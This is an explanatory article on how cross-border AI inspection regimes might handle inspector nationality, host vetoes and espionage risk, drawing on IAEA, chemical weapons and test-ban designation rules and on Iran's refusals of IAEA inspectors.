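# Inspector nationality, host vetoes and espionage risk in cross-border AI inspection

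## Why it matters which country an AI inspector comes from

International AI inspection is a proposed form of arms control. States that agreed to limit or test AI development would let foreign inspectors into the data centres where AI chips run, and perhaps into the laboratories where companies design AI models, so that each could check whether the others were complying. Inspectors have done comparable work under nuclear, missile and chemical weapons treaties since the Cold War, and governments have long argued over who those inspectors should be. The argument is likely to be sharper over AI because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, each of which treats the other as its main competitor.

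*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest training runs (the computations that turn data into a working AI model) and supervise medium-sized ones. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the most advanced AI development. Under the draft, a supervised run may start only when inspectors representing both countries are at the site and have approved it in writing, and either country's inspectors may withhold approval.

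Suppose an American company wants to start such a run at a data centre in Texas, and China puts forward an engineer who used to train large models in Beijing. Before approving the run, the engineer has to read the training code to confirm that it uses only permitted techniques. The draft forbids inspectors to carry away data or storage devices, but an experienced engineer will remember much of the code. The US government has to decide whether to let the engineer in, and the Chinese government will face the same decision when the data centre is in Hangzhou and the engineer comes from California.

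In arms control terms, the United States is the host state here, where the inspection takes place, and China is the inspecting party, the state or international body that sends the inspectors. Designation is the procedure that entitles a named person to inspect in a given state. Refusal is the host's rejection of a proposed inspector, and the right to refuse is called a host veto. Some hosts can also cancel their consent to an inspector they had already accepted, which is called withdrawal of designation. The engineer from Beijing would be a rival-state inspector in Texas. A Brazilian doing the same job would be a third-country inspector, a national of neither the host state nor the state that wants the inspection.

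### What an inspector would do there

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could check on each other. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure the declared chips stay where they are. MIRI's *Summary* of the study adds that inspectors would examine chips for tampering and audit the site's security.

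Finding out what the chips have been doing is harder. A data centre can keep a log of its jobs, and inspectors can test the log by rerunning a sample of those jobs on computers that both sides trust. They then add up the hours to see whether enough chip time is missing to hide a violation. According to Scher and colleagues, sixteen H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip of 2025, need about a week for 10²² operations, the size at which supervision begins in their draft. The ban begins at 10²⁴, a hundred times more. At the same rate, sixteen chips would need about two years for a banned run, and ten thousand chips a little over a day. One unexplained weekend in a large data centre's log would therefore be long enough to hide a banned run, so an inspector has to understand the log well enough to notice that the weekend is odd.

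An inspector might also watch a model being tested. The host could hand over a weaker model than the one it uses, so someone has to verify that the two are the same without exposing the model to the testers or the test questions to the host. Even then, the tests may not measure much. MIRI notes that as of 2026 AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

In principle, machines could do much of this. Chips could report their own location, and meters on the power and network cables could show what kind of computation was running. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of such methods still needed years of research, and that physical access could often substitute for them. Progress since then has been limited. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the firm's own pilot on a single rack of chips and another company's test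 site, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment. Amodo builds these tools, so it has an interest in promoting them. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, optimistic experts expect that hardware suitable for use between rival states would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think it is impossible.

A treaty signed before technical verification tools mature would have to rely on people. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a pause agreed today would probably mean switching data centres off and depending on inspectors and satellites, and that the technical tools would let the data centres turn back on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates human inspection "currently deployable" but labour-intensive.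 Inspectors who visit periodically also cannot watch continuously.

Most people who have drafted AI agreements have accepted those limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight detailed proposals and found on-site inspectors in seven of them. Six also include challenge inspections, which take place at short notice at a site where someone suspects a violation. The paper analyzes only technical feasibility and sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions, which include the inspector's nationality.

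### Who would send the inspectors

Nearly every scenario centres on two governments, but other parties also have a stake. Private companies own many of the data centres and most of the secrets inside them. Countries without leading AI companies might supply inspectors. Many proposals also add an inspectorate, a standing body that employs inspectors and sends them out under a treaty.

In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari use a database of 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015 to sort past inspection practice into three models of inspector.

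- **Party-on-party:** the states inspect each other. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.
- **Agreement-established:** the treaty creates a new body with its own staff. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, with roughly a hundred inspectors, is the usual example.
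- **Delegated:** the treaty gives the job to a body that already exists. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, later took on the checks that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires.

The choice of inspection model largely determines which countries the inspectors come from. When two states inspect each other, the inspectors almost by definition come from a rival state, and a host that won't accept them can't have the treaty. An international body can draw its staff from many countries, some of them by secondment (a government lends an employee and usually goes on paying the salary), so a host can object to some nationalities and still receive a team. Under IAEA rules, for instance, a state may turn down a proposed inspector. Delegating inspection to an existing body brings in that body's staff and habits along with its rules. A treaty can also combine models,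 as the MIRI draft does by giving a treaty body its own technical staff and also having American and Chinese inspectors present.

Past treaties are only a modest guide to which inspection model AI would need. In the database, bilateral treaties use party-on-party inspectors 95% of the time, and multilateral ones use an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues consider this strong precedent for an international inspectorate in a multilateral AI treaty. The contrast with bilateral treaties is large, but 47.4% is less than half, and the figures reflect what states were willing to sign, which may differ from what caught violations.

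*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) points out that writers on AI tend to treat two kinds of inspection as one. IAEA inspectors mainly check that a civilian nuclear programme really is civilian, while treaties such as the INF let rivals check limits on each other's weapons. A large AI data centre does not fit neatly into either category, since the same chips can train a medical model one week and a cyberweapon the next. A government could reasonably accept a foreign inspector at a power reactor and still object to the same inspector entering the building where its best AI model is being trained.

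### The fear of spying and the fear of finding nothing

The host fears that inspection will serve as cover for espionage. Two kinds of secret matter most. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, hundreds of billions or more in the largest systems, and whoever copies them has the model. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or its results better. Stealing weights requires a disk or a network connection because the file is enormous, but a method can be short enough to explain in conversation, which is why the background of the person reading the code matters so much in the Texas case. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their proposal.

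These problems also arise outside AI. In early 1963, the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States was asking for seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit sites, where they might see other things as well. The two sides had other disagreements too, and the talks failed to produce a complete ban. The treaty that followed later that year left out underground tests, which most needed inspectors. The UN board calls the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff, in which access sufficient to prove compliance may also expose what makes a state secure. A common remedy is managed access, which sets agreed limits on what inspectors may see or touch.

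The inspecting party has the opposite fear, that an inspection will go smoothly and find nothing because the team was incapable of finding anything. One possible reason is a lack of skill. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate would struggle to hire such engineers even if it could recruit from every country. Excluding Americans and Chinese would make this harder, because most of these engineers learned their skills in those two countries.

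Inspectors also depend on the host for visas, escorts and access to sites, so a team that expects to return next month has a reason not to make trouble. A host veto adds to the problem because it lets a government turn away the people most likely to notice a violation. If the United States rejects a Chinese engineer, China cannot tell whether the refusal protects trade secrets or hides a violation, and the United States may be unable to prove its good faith without revealing the secrets it was trying to protect.

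A third-country inspector can avoid some conflicts of interest, but may still lack expertise or the equal trust of both sides. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, an Australian commentary, makes the case for Australia. A verifier whose country has leading AI companies might go easy on them or use an inspection to spy on their rivals' methods, and Australia has no such companies to favour. This argument about motive is sound, but the commentary also concedes that Australia's alliance with the United States makes Beijing and Washington unlikely to trust it equally. Without an advanced AI industry, Australia also has fewer people who know what a suspicious training run looks like. The UN board, too, cites the difficulty of finding a third party whom everyone trusts as a reason to prefer checks built into hardware.

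### Where things stood in December 2026

As far as is publicly known, no state had agreed by early December 2026 to let a foreign government or international body inspect AI development on its territory, and no rival states had announced a trial of such an inspection. The closest arrangements are voluntary and involve friendly countries. The Lowy Institute's commentary mentions a memorandum in which the American company Anthropic commits to joint safety evaluations with Australia's AI Safety Institute, together with the institute's American, British and Japanese counterparts.

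In September 2026 Washington and Beijing set up a regular dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration prefers to call "super intelligence", and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, pointed out that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, responded to the news by warning against any drift "toward global governance". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would still fall far short of letting the other country's engineers do the testing.

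Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent's account, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), includes no way to check that either side complies. In the same week, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. A government that is restricting remote use of the chips seems unlikely to give Chinese engineers physical access to them any time soon.

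Researchers have gone further than the diplomats. On 24 November a group of Chinese and Western authors published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper on how the two countries might verify commitments about AI. It concludes that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research, testing, and engagement with governments and industry. Even a plan that favours inspection, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), treats trial inspections of data centres by an international agency as a long-term goal. It notes that the IAEA's model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after the agency was founded, and lists American and allied concern about Chinese espionage among the things that could cause the plan to fail.

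## How a state approves or refuses an inspector

A state that joins an inspection treaty agrees to let inspectors in, but it usually keeps some say over which ones. How much say depends on procedural details, such as how long the host has to respond to a proposed inspector and what happens if it never does. The IAEA has changed these details several times since 1957, and the changes make the purpose of each detail fairly clear.

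### From consultation to consent

The IAEA's founding Statute, reprinted in MCIS CNS's *NPT Briefing Book* (2010), gives the host state no veto. Article XII lets the IAEA send inspectors "designated by the Agency after consultation with the State or States concerned". A government could object to a candidate during the consultation, but the IAEA could send the person anyway.

The drafters also tried to make nationality irrelevant. IAEA staff may not take instructions from any government, they must keep the industrial secrets they learn at work, and member states promise not to influence them. Legally, a Soviet inspector was an international official with a Soviet passport. Hosts did not have to rely on that legal status, because the IAEA inspects under agreements with individual states, and a state could ask for better terms in its own agreement.

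By 1961 the better terms had become standard. *The Agency's Inspectorate* (1961), a memorandum by the IAEA's Director General that specialists call the Inspectors Document, sets out a procedure for negotiators to copy into each agreement. The Director General writes to the host with the candidate's name, nationality and grade, certifies the candidate's qualifications, and consults further if the host asks. The host has 30 days to reply. It may object then or at any later time, and after an objection the Director General must propose someone else. A Director General who thinks a state's repeated refusals would impede inspections may refer the matter to the Board of Governors, the group of member governments that supervises the agency.

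Within four years of the Statute's entry into force, consultation had become something close to consent, although the Statute itself had not been amended. The 1961 provisions were a guide and bound nobody until an agreement incorporated them, so the host veto entered IAEA practice one agreement at a time.

The Board itself was uneasy about who the inspectors would be. An IAEA memorandum of 1960 already contained the same rules on objections and visas, but the Board kept the subject open until it had settled how to recruit inspectors and from what sources. On 29 June 1961 it decided that the Director General could appoint inspection staff only after submitting their applications to the Board for approval. A candidate must therefore be accepted first by the governments on the Board and then by the host, which considers the same candidate twice if it also has a seat on the Board.

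### The model agreement of the 1970s

The Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970 and obliged every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspection. Governments soon negotiated a standard agreement for these inspections, which the IAEA published as document INFCIRC/153. It remains the basis of ordinary nuclear inspection. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) reports that 159 states had concluded such agreements by March 2009.

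Paragraph 9 settles the principle. The IAEA "shall secure the consent of the State" to each designation, which is much stronger than the Statute's consultation. Paragraphs 85 and 86 supply the procedure:

1. The Director General writes to the state with the name, qualifications, nationality and grade of the official proposed, plus any other relevant particulars.
2. The state replies within 30 days.
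3. If the state accepts, the Director General may designate the official and tells the state so.
4. The state grants the inspector a visa "as quickly as possible", where one is necessary.
5. If the state objects, at this stage or at any time afterwards, the IAEA proposes one or more alternatives.
6. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General refers them to the Board.

A state can block an inspector at the second step by not replying to the letter. A state that doesn't reply within 30 days has broken its obligation, but the Director General may designate only officials whom the state has accepted, so the candidate still cannot serve as an inspector there. A ministry that doesn't want to refuse a Canadian or an Indian openly can therefore leave the letter unanswered, and the IAEA must decide how many reminders to send.

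The drafters anticipated this problem only for the period when an agreement first enters into force. The IAEA then has to check the state's opening inventory of nuclear material, and a slow answer on inspectors would hold up everything else. Under paragraph 85, those first designations should therefore be completed within 30 days if possible, with temporary ones made if not. The paragraph does not specify whether a temporary inspector also needs the state's consent. Paragraph 9 suggests so, since it makes no exception.

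Under both the 1961 rules and the designation paragraphs of INFCIRC/153, a state can refuse an inspector on any grounds and does not have to give reasons. A host may object because it suspects a candidate of working for an intelligence service, because the candidate was difficult on the last visit, or because of the candidate's nationality. The procedure covers candidates individually, and no provision allows a state to exclude a whole nationality. But the Director General's letter states each candidate's nationality, so a host can keep out all citizens of one country by refusing each of them in turn.

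The right to object at any time is probably the most useful part of the approval process for a host with something to hide. Before a routine inspection, the IAEA must give at least 24 hours' notice at the most sensitive plants (those handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%) and at least a week's notice at most others. The notice must include the inspectors' names and the places they will visit, so the host learns who is going where while it still has an unrestricted right to object. It could accept a centrifuge specialist in January, then withdraw its consent months later when a notice lists the specialist for a particular building. Once the state asks, the Director General must immediately confirm that the specialist's designation is withdrawn.

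INFCIRC/153 allows the IAEA to carry out some routine inspections at random and without notice, so the host does not learn in advance which inspectors are coming. Read literally, though, the host's right to object at "any other time" would still let it reject an inspector who has already arrived at the gate.

### What the Board can do about refusals

The IAEA's remedy against a host that abuses its right to refuse inspectors is to refer the matter to its Board. It can do so only if the host has refused repeatedly, the refusals would impede inspections, and the IAEA has offered alternatives. A host that refuses every inspector from one country but accepts many from elsewhere may never be referred, because inspections continue.

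Under INFCIRC/153, the Board considers the refusals "with a view to appropriate action", but the document does not list which actions are appropriate. Under paragraph 18, if the Board decides that an action by the state is essential and urgent for verification, it can call on the state to take that action without delay, even during a formal dispute. The Board could presumably use this power to demand that a state accept a workable number of inspectors. Nothing in the agreement lets the Board force a state to admit an inspector whom the state has refused.

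Paragraph 19 allows stronger measures, but it requires the more serious finding that the IAEA cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed out of weapons. Before acting on it, the Board must weigh how much assurance it still has and give the state every reasonable chance to supply more. The Board can then use the measures in Article XII of the Statute, which include reporting the state to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly, cutting off IAEA assistance, and calling for the return of materials and equipment that the state received through the agency. If a state persistently violates its obligations, the General Conference of all members can suspend its membership rights by a two-thirds vote on the Board's recommendation.

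The Board decides most questions by a simple majority of those present and voting, and no government has a veto there, so winning a vote is less difficult than establishing a violation. A state that refuses an inspector is exercising a right under the agreement, so the Board cannot treat the refusal itself as a violation. It has to show that the refusals, taken together, have stopped the agency from doing its job. A host can avoid such a finding by refusing only the best inspectors, and Iran has used this latitude more than once.

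The penalties also hurt some states far more than others. A small country with a research reactor and fuel supplied through the IAEA has something to lose if assistance stops. The United States and China would lose very little, and each can veto a Security Council resolution. An AI agreement that copied the IAEA's penalties along with its designation rules would therefore do little to deter the two states that matter most.

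The state and the IAEA can also go to arbitration, which is slower. If they disagree about what the agreement means and cannot settle it by negotiation, either may ask for a tribunal of three arbitrators. Each side picks one, and those two elect a chairman. If one side delays for 30 days, the other can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to make the appointment. The tribunal's decision binds both parties. A state cannot use the tribunal to contest a finding the Board makes under paragraph 19, but it could dispute whether its refusals were "repeated" or impeded anything.

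### Silence as consent

The discovery in 1991 that Iraq had a secret weapons programme exposed the weakness of the whole inspection system. Rosenthal and colleagues recount that the IAEA had missed the programme, although some of it was in buildings next to ones its inspectors were visiting. Most of the reforms that followed concerned information and access, because the old agreements largely confined inspectors to fixed points inside declared facilities. But officials also reviewed the administrative rules that slowed inspectors down, including those on designation.

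The result was the Model Additional Protocol, an agreement that a state can add to its existing safeguards agreement. *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997), a report by the IAEA's Director General, reproduces the text that the Board approved on 15 May 1997. Two short articles of the protocol deal with the movement of inspectors.

Under Article 11, by contrast, silence counts as acceptance. Once the Director General notifies the state that the Board has approved an official as an inspector, the official counts as designated unless the state rejects them within three months. Article 11 treats a registered letter as received seven days after the IAEA sends it, so the state cannot claim that the letter got lost. If the IAEA posts the letter on 1 March, the state has until about 8 June to object.

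Article 12 similarly gives the state one month from the request to provide a visa. The visa must allow multiple entries where the inspector needs them and last at least a year, and the state must renew it for as long as the designation continues. Under INFCIRC/153, a host could accept an inspector in writing and then delay the visa, and it would be hard to prove that the host had not acted "as quickly as possible".

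Host states keep most of their power to refuse inspectors under the protocol. They can still reject anyone without giving a reason or ask for a designation to be withdrawn later, and they now have three months to decide instead of 30 days. Other rules of the older agreement still apply where they are compatible with the protocol, so the IAEA still has to offer alternatives and the Director General can still go to the Board. However, a state can no longer refuse an inspector by failing to reply. It has to do so in writing, which requires an official to make the decision and put their name to it.

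A less obvious change, which may matter as much, is that Article 11 has the Director General notify the state of "any Agency official" whom the Board approves, rather than propose particular officials for a particular state, as in the older procedure. If the IAEA does this consistently, each state ends up with a large pool of designated inspectors, so losing one to an objection does less damage.

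The negotiating history explains fairly clearly why the IAEA wanted these changes. In 1996 its Secretariat, the agency's permanent staff, sorted its proposals into those it could carry out under existing law and those that needed new authority, in a table reprinted in the second volume of the history (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010). The table lists simplified designation as needing new authority, as one would expect, since INFCIRC/153 requires actual acceptance. It lists long-term visas, or entry without a visa, as possible under existing law, with a note that they are necessary for unannounced inspections.

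The reasoning on visas is sound. States had already agreed in INFCIRC/153 that the IAEA could arrive without warning, and an inspector who has to apply for a visa before each trip alerts the state by applying. The Additional Protocol made the problem more pressing by giving the IAEA access to additional places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours for another building on a site where inspectors are already at work. An inspector who is still waiting for a visa can make little use of such access. The IAEA had by then run trials of surprise inspections at fuel plants in the United States and Sweden and at research reactors in Canada and South Africa, and it expected to do more of them.

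It is harder to establish why states resisted, or whether they resisted much. Delegates from 61 countries negotiated the protocol in four sessions between July 1996 and April 1997, and the January session alone took 26 meetings. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck devote chapters to twelve disputed issues, including environmental sampling, advance notice and managed access, but not designation. This suggests that designation caused less trouble than the others, probably because a state lost so little by agreeing to it. Governments that worried about cost and the burden on industry had more important issues to dispute, such as which factories they would have to declare.

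Hosts worried more broadly about secrecy, and they did get some protections for it. The committee told the Board that it wanted a stringent regime for confidential information. Article 15 of the protocol accordingly requires rules on how the IAEA handles secrets, its staff's terms of employment, and what happens after a leak. Article 7 lets a host ask for managed access. A state that trusts those protections has less need to refuse individual inspectors, though the record contains no evidence that delegates traded one for the other.

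In the same talks, the negotiators let a majority of the Board change what equipment states must report on, but kept each state's right to reject any inspector the Board approved. The protocol lists the equipment in annexes, and the negotiators had to decide who could amend them. Egypt and Syria were among those who wanted each state to approve every change. Finland suggested that a change should take effect after 90 days unless the state entered a reservation, which is close to what Article 11 does for inspectors. The committee rejected both ideas. The Board can amend the lists on its own, and every state with a protocol has to comply within four months.

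The protocol also binds only the states that accept it. Rosenthal and colleagues counted 85 states without nuclear weapons that had done so by March 2009. Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico had not, although each had more than one nuclear facility. The five recognised nuclear powers could choose which measures to adopt. The United States accepted all of them, while China and Russia accepted only those relevant to their dealings with states that have no nuclear weapons. Silent consent is therefore well established in nuclear inspection, but mostly outside the great powers that would have to accept AI inspectors.

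### Chemical weapons, nuclear tests and missiles

Unlike the IAEA, negotiators of other treaties in the 1990s restricted when a host may object to an inspector. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its designation rules in Part II of its Verification Annex. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has very similar rules in Part II of its Protocol, but it has never entered into force, so nobody has applied them in a real inspection.

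| Rules | Who is listed | Time to object | Permitted grounds | Can the host strike someone once an inspection is announced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA model agreement (INFCIRC/153) | Officials proposed for that state, with name, qualifications, nationality and grade | 30 days to reply, and silence is not acceptance; the state may also object at any later time | Any; no reason required | Yes; no rule prevents it |
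| IAEA Additional Protocol | Any official whom the Board approves as an inspector | Three months, after which silence is acceptance; the state may request withdrawal later | Any; no reason required | Yes; no rule prevents it |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspectors and assistants proposed by the OPCW's staff, with name, nationality, rank, qualifications and experience | 30 days after acknowledging the list, after which silence is acceptance; a later objection takes effect after 30 days | Any; the state may give a reason | No |
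| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | People nominated by member states or by the Director-General, with name, nationality, date of birth, sex, rank, qualifications and experience | 30 days after acknowledging the list, after which silence is acceptance; a later objection takes effect after 30 days | Any; the state may give a reason | No |

The last column shows the biggest difference. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that has received notice of an inspection may not try to remove anyone named on the team. At other times it may object to a designated inspector, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. For a challenge inspection, the host may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the border, and it cannot use that time to exclude a chemist who could identify a banned substance.

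Both treaties also have a referral procedure like the IAEA's. If the head of the inspectorate thinks that refusals are preventing the designation of enough inspectors or otherwise hampering the work, the head must refer the matter to the treaty's Executive Council. The IAEA's 1961 rules left referral to the Director General's discretion. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stricter visa rule than the Additional Protocol. A state must issue visas within 30 days of acknowledging the list of inspectors, and the visas must be valid for at least two years.

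The Convention has a separate rule for observers. A state that requests a challenge inspection may ask to send an observer, who may be its own citizen and therefore often comes from a rival of the host. The host should normally accept the observer. If it refuses, the refusal goes into the final inspection report. This sanction is mild but sensible, because the people judging whether the host has complied will see the refusal.

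New START, the US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that expired in February 2026, had no international inspectorate. The two governments exchanged lists of their own inspectors, so an American objection to a name went directly to Moscow, and the two governments had to settle any dispute in a joint commission. When every inspector comes from the rival state, refusing one for nationality alone is pointless. Each side also knows that the other can retaliate, so a government that strikes ten experienced inspectors from the other side's list should expect to lose ten of its own.

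### Which rules make refusal cheap

To compare these rules, suppose an AI inspectorate adopted each in turn and proposed sending the engineer from Beijing to inspect the data centre in Texas.

Under the rules of INFCIRC/153, Washington can refuse an inspector with almost no consequences. It can leave the letter unanswered. It can also accept the engineer, wait to see which data centre the inspectorate is interested in, and object then. The inspectorate would have to propose someone else and allow up to another 30 days for a reply. That delay is only a nuisance when inspectors are weighing plutonium, because the plutonium will still be there a month later. But a banned training run may take only a day or so in a large data centre, so the same delay could outlast the run and leave time to alter the logs.

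The same delay can work against the host. When a supervised run is waiting for approval under the MIRI draft, an American refusal would leave an American company paying for idle chips while China found another engineer. But when inspectors are looking for something the host has not declared, refusing them does the host little harm and may even benefit it. An AI treaty probably needs stricter limits on refusal in that case than when the host is waiting for permission.

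The Additional Protocol's silent consent would stop a state from stalling by ignoring the letter, and its visa rule would stop it from stalling in a second way. These changes are useful and would place little burden on a state acting in good faith, but they would not stop Washington from objecting at the last minute. The chemical weapons rule would, and it seems the most valuable of the three for AI, because the host has to decide whether to accept an engineer before it knows which log the engineer will read.

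None of these rules does much to stop a state from refusing many inspectors at the outset. On the day the first list arrives, the United States and China could each refuse all of the other's citizens on it without giving a reason. No treaty in the table caps the number of refusals. The only check is that the head of the inspectorate can judge that too few inspectors are left or that the work is suffering, and governments then debate it. That works tolerably well when inspectors are roughly interchangeable. But an AI inspectorate might have 200 people on its list and only five who could find a disguised training run in a data centre's records. If a host refused those five, the inspectorate would still seem to have enough inspectors, because 195 would remain.

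## How states have used the right to refuse

Iran has publicly barred IAEA inspectors at least three times, in 2007, 2010 and 2023, and each time its officials cited a state's right to reject inspectors. The number of inspectors refused is a poor guide to the harm done. The IAEA said it could manage without the 38 inspectors Iran barred in 2007, but its head called the loss of about eight in 2023 a very serious blow.

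### Thirty-eight inspectors in 2007

In December 2006 the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran, through Resolution 1737, over its uranium enrichment, which can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. A month later Alaeddin Boroujerdi, a senior member of Iran's parliament, said that Iran had barred 38 inspectors. *MP says Iran bars 38 U.N. atomic inspectors* (Blair 2007) reports that an Iranian news agency called this a "first step" in limiting cooperation, as parliament had demanded after the sanctions. The year before, Iran had taken the milder measure of temporarily denying visas to some inspectors in retaliation for Western pressure, according to Ynet's *Iran bars 38 UN atomic inspectors*.

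Iranian officials disagreed about whether nationality mattered. Boroujerdi said that it was "not the main basis for us". Four days later, according to an account reproduced in Iran Watch's *Iran Bans 38 IAEA Inspectors from Nations in Support of UNSC Resolution* (2007), an anonymous Iranian diplomat said that inspectors from countries behind measures such as Resolution 1737 would stay out until those countries reversed their policy. The Security Council had adopted the resolution unanimously, so a literal ban would have covered Russians and Chinese too. The diplomat more likely meant the European governments that drafted it.

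Iran did not publish the nationalities of the 38 inspectors. The diplomat mentioned only one, a Belgian whom Iran accused of leaking confidential information to other countries and the media and had wanted to blacklist before the ban.

The ban seems to have had little practical effect. According to the diplomat, the IAEA had proposed more than 200 inspectors for Iran, so the ban removed fewer than a fifth of them. The IAEA asked Iran to reconsider, but *Statement by IAEA Spokesperson, Melissa Fleming on Iran* (Fleming, 2007) said that enough inspectors remained to carry out the inspections.

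### Two inspectors in 2010

The dispute in 2010 was about what two inspectors had reported. Crail's *IAEA, Iran Clash on Inspections Report* traces it to a visit in January, when inspectors learned that an Iranian laboratory had been researching pyroprocessing, a method of producing uranium metal that could be useful for weapons. When they returned in April, the equipment was gone. The IAEA reported this on 31 May, and Iran denied both the research and the removal. Iran's letter objecting to the two inspectors arrived on 10 June, according to the IAEA's *Inspectors in Iran* (2010).

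Ali Akbar Salehi, who ran Iran's nuclear programme, said that the pair had filed a "false" report. He also accused them of leaking information about Iran's nuclear work before its official announcement, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran bars two UN nuclear inspectors* (2010). The two accusations must concern different information, since a leak has to be true. Iran had another grievance, as the Security Council had voted for a fourth round of sanctions on 9 June, the day before the letter arrived.

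On 13 September, Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's Director General, told the Board that Iran's "repeated objection" to inspectors who knew its facilities "hampers the inspection process" (quoted in World Nuclear News, *IAEA appoints new head of inspections*). His wording echoes the agreement's test for referring refusals to the Board, probably on purpose. Two days later, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA argued that the refusal could hardly matter, because Iran had accepted 150 inspectors and only about ten were usually in the country.

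The American ambassador, Glyn Davies, wanted the Board to take up the matter, arguing that no state had previously banned inspectors "because they report accurately". The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of 118 developing countries that includes Iran, sided with Iran and said that a state does not have to give the IAEA reasons for refusing an inspector. The bloc was right about the text of the agreement. A former IAEA official quoted by Crail thought an arbitration tribunal was unlikely to rule against Iran, and said that the Director General could only describe the obstruction in his reports.

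### Exclusion by nationality, in Iran and the United States

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. According to the text reproduced by NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, Iran promised to raise the number of designated inspectors to between 130 and 150. It also promised to "generally allow" the designation of inspectors from countries that have diplomatic relations with it.

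The clause reads as a concession, but it also confirmed the exclusion of inspectors from countries without diplomatic relations with Iran. CBS News' *Iran voices conditions for U.N. nuclear inspections* reports that Abbas Araghchi, then Iran's deputy foreign minister, told members of parliament that American and Canadian inspectors could not come. The United States had broken off relations with Iran after the 1979 revolution, and Canada had done so in 2012. Israelis were excluded too, since Iran does not recognise Israel. The US government had thus accepted a deal that its own citizens could not help verify on the ground.

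It gave up little by doing so. Thomas Shea, an IAEA inspector for more than two decades, says in KRCU Public Radio's *Nuke Inspectors Gear Up For Iran, But Americans Unlikely To Be Included* (2015) that Iran was accepting no American inspectors before the deal either. Shea wanted more Americans on the IAEA's staff because their government paid a quarter of the agency's budget. Trevor Findlay of Harvard University thought that sending them to Iran might do harm, because American members of UN teams had been "counterproductive" in Iraq, which accused them of spying. He suggested that the United States could contribute more in Vienna, where the IAEA analyses inspectors' reports. That would recover only part of the excluded expertise, because analysts in Vienna depend on what inspectors notice and write down.

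American law also excludes inspectors by nationality. Under the U.S. Code's *IAEA inspections and visits*, no national of a country that the Secretary of State lists as a sponsor of terrorism may enter the United States to carry out an IAEA inspection under the Additional Protocol. Iran has been on the list since 1984, so Iranian inspectors are kept out regardless of their past conduct, as American inspectors are in Iran. The American rule is stricter because it states no exception, while Iran's clause is qualified by the word "generally".

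The American ban is an odd defence against espionage because it does not cover Russian or Chinese inspectors, whose countries are not on the terrorism list. For them, the law relies on measures that apply to inspectors of every nationality. US government personnel must accompany IAEA inspectors at all times on site, and the President must have the sites assessed for counterintelligence risks at least every five years. The nationality ban looks more like a political judgement about a few governments than an estimate of who might steal secrets.

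### September 2023

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran stopped carrying out its nuclear commitments under the deal in February 2021. By 2023 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade, and the IAEA was still asking about traces of uranium at two undeclared sites. On 14 September that year, France, Germany and Britain announced that they would keep sanctions due to end in October. The same day, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran withdraws further IAEA inspector designations*, 63 IAEA member states called on Iran to meet its obligations.

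Two days later Iran withdrew the designation of several inspectors. Grossi (2023), in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, said this had removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country, including people with "unique knowledge in enrichment technology". Iran had withdrawn another experienced inspector's designation shortly before.

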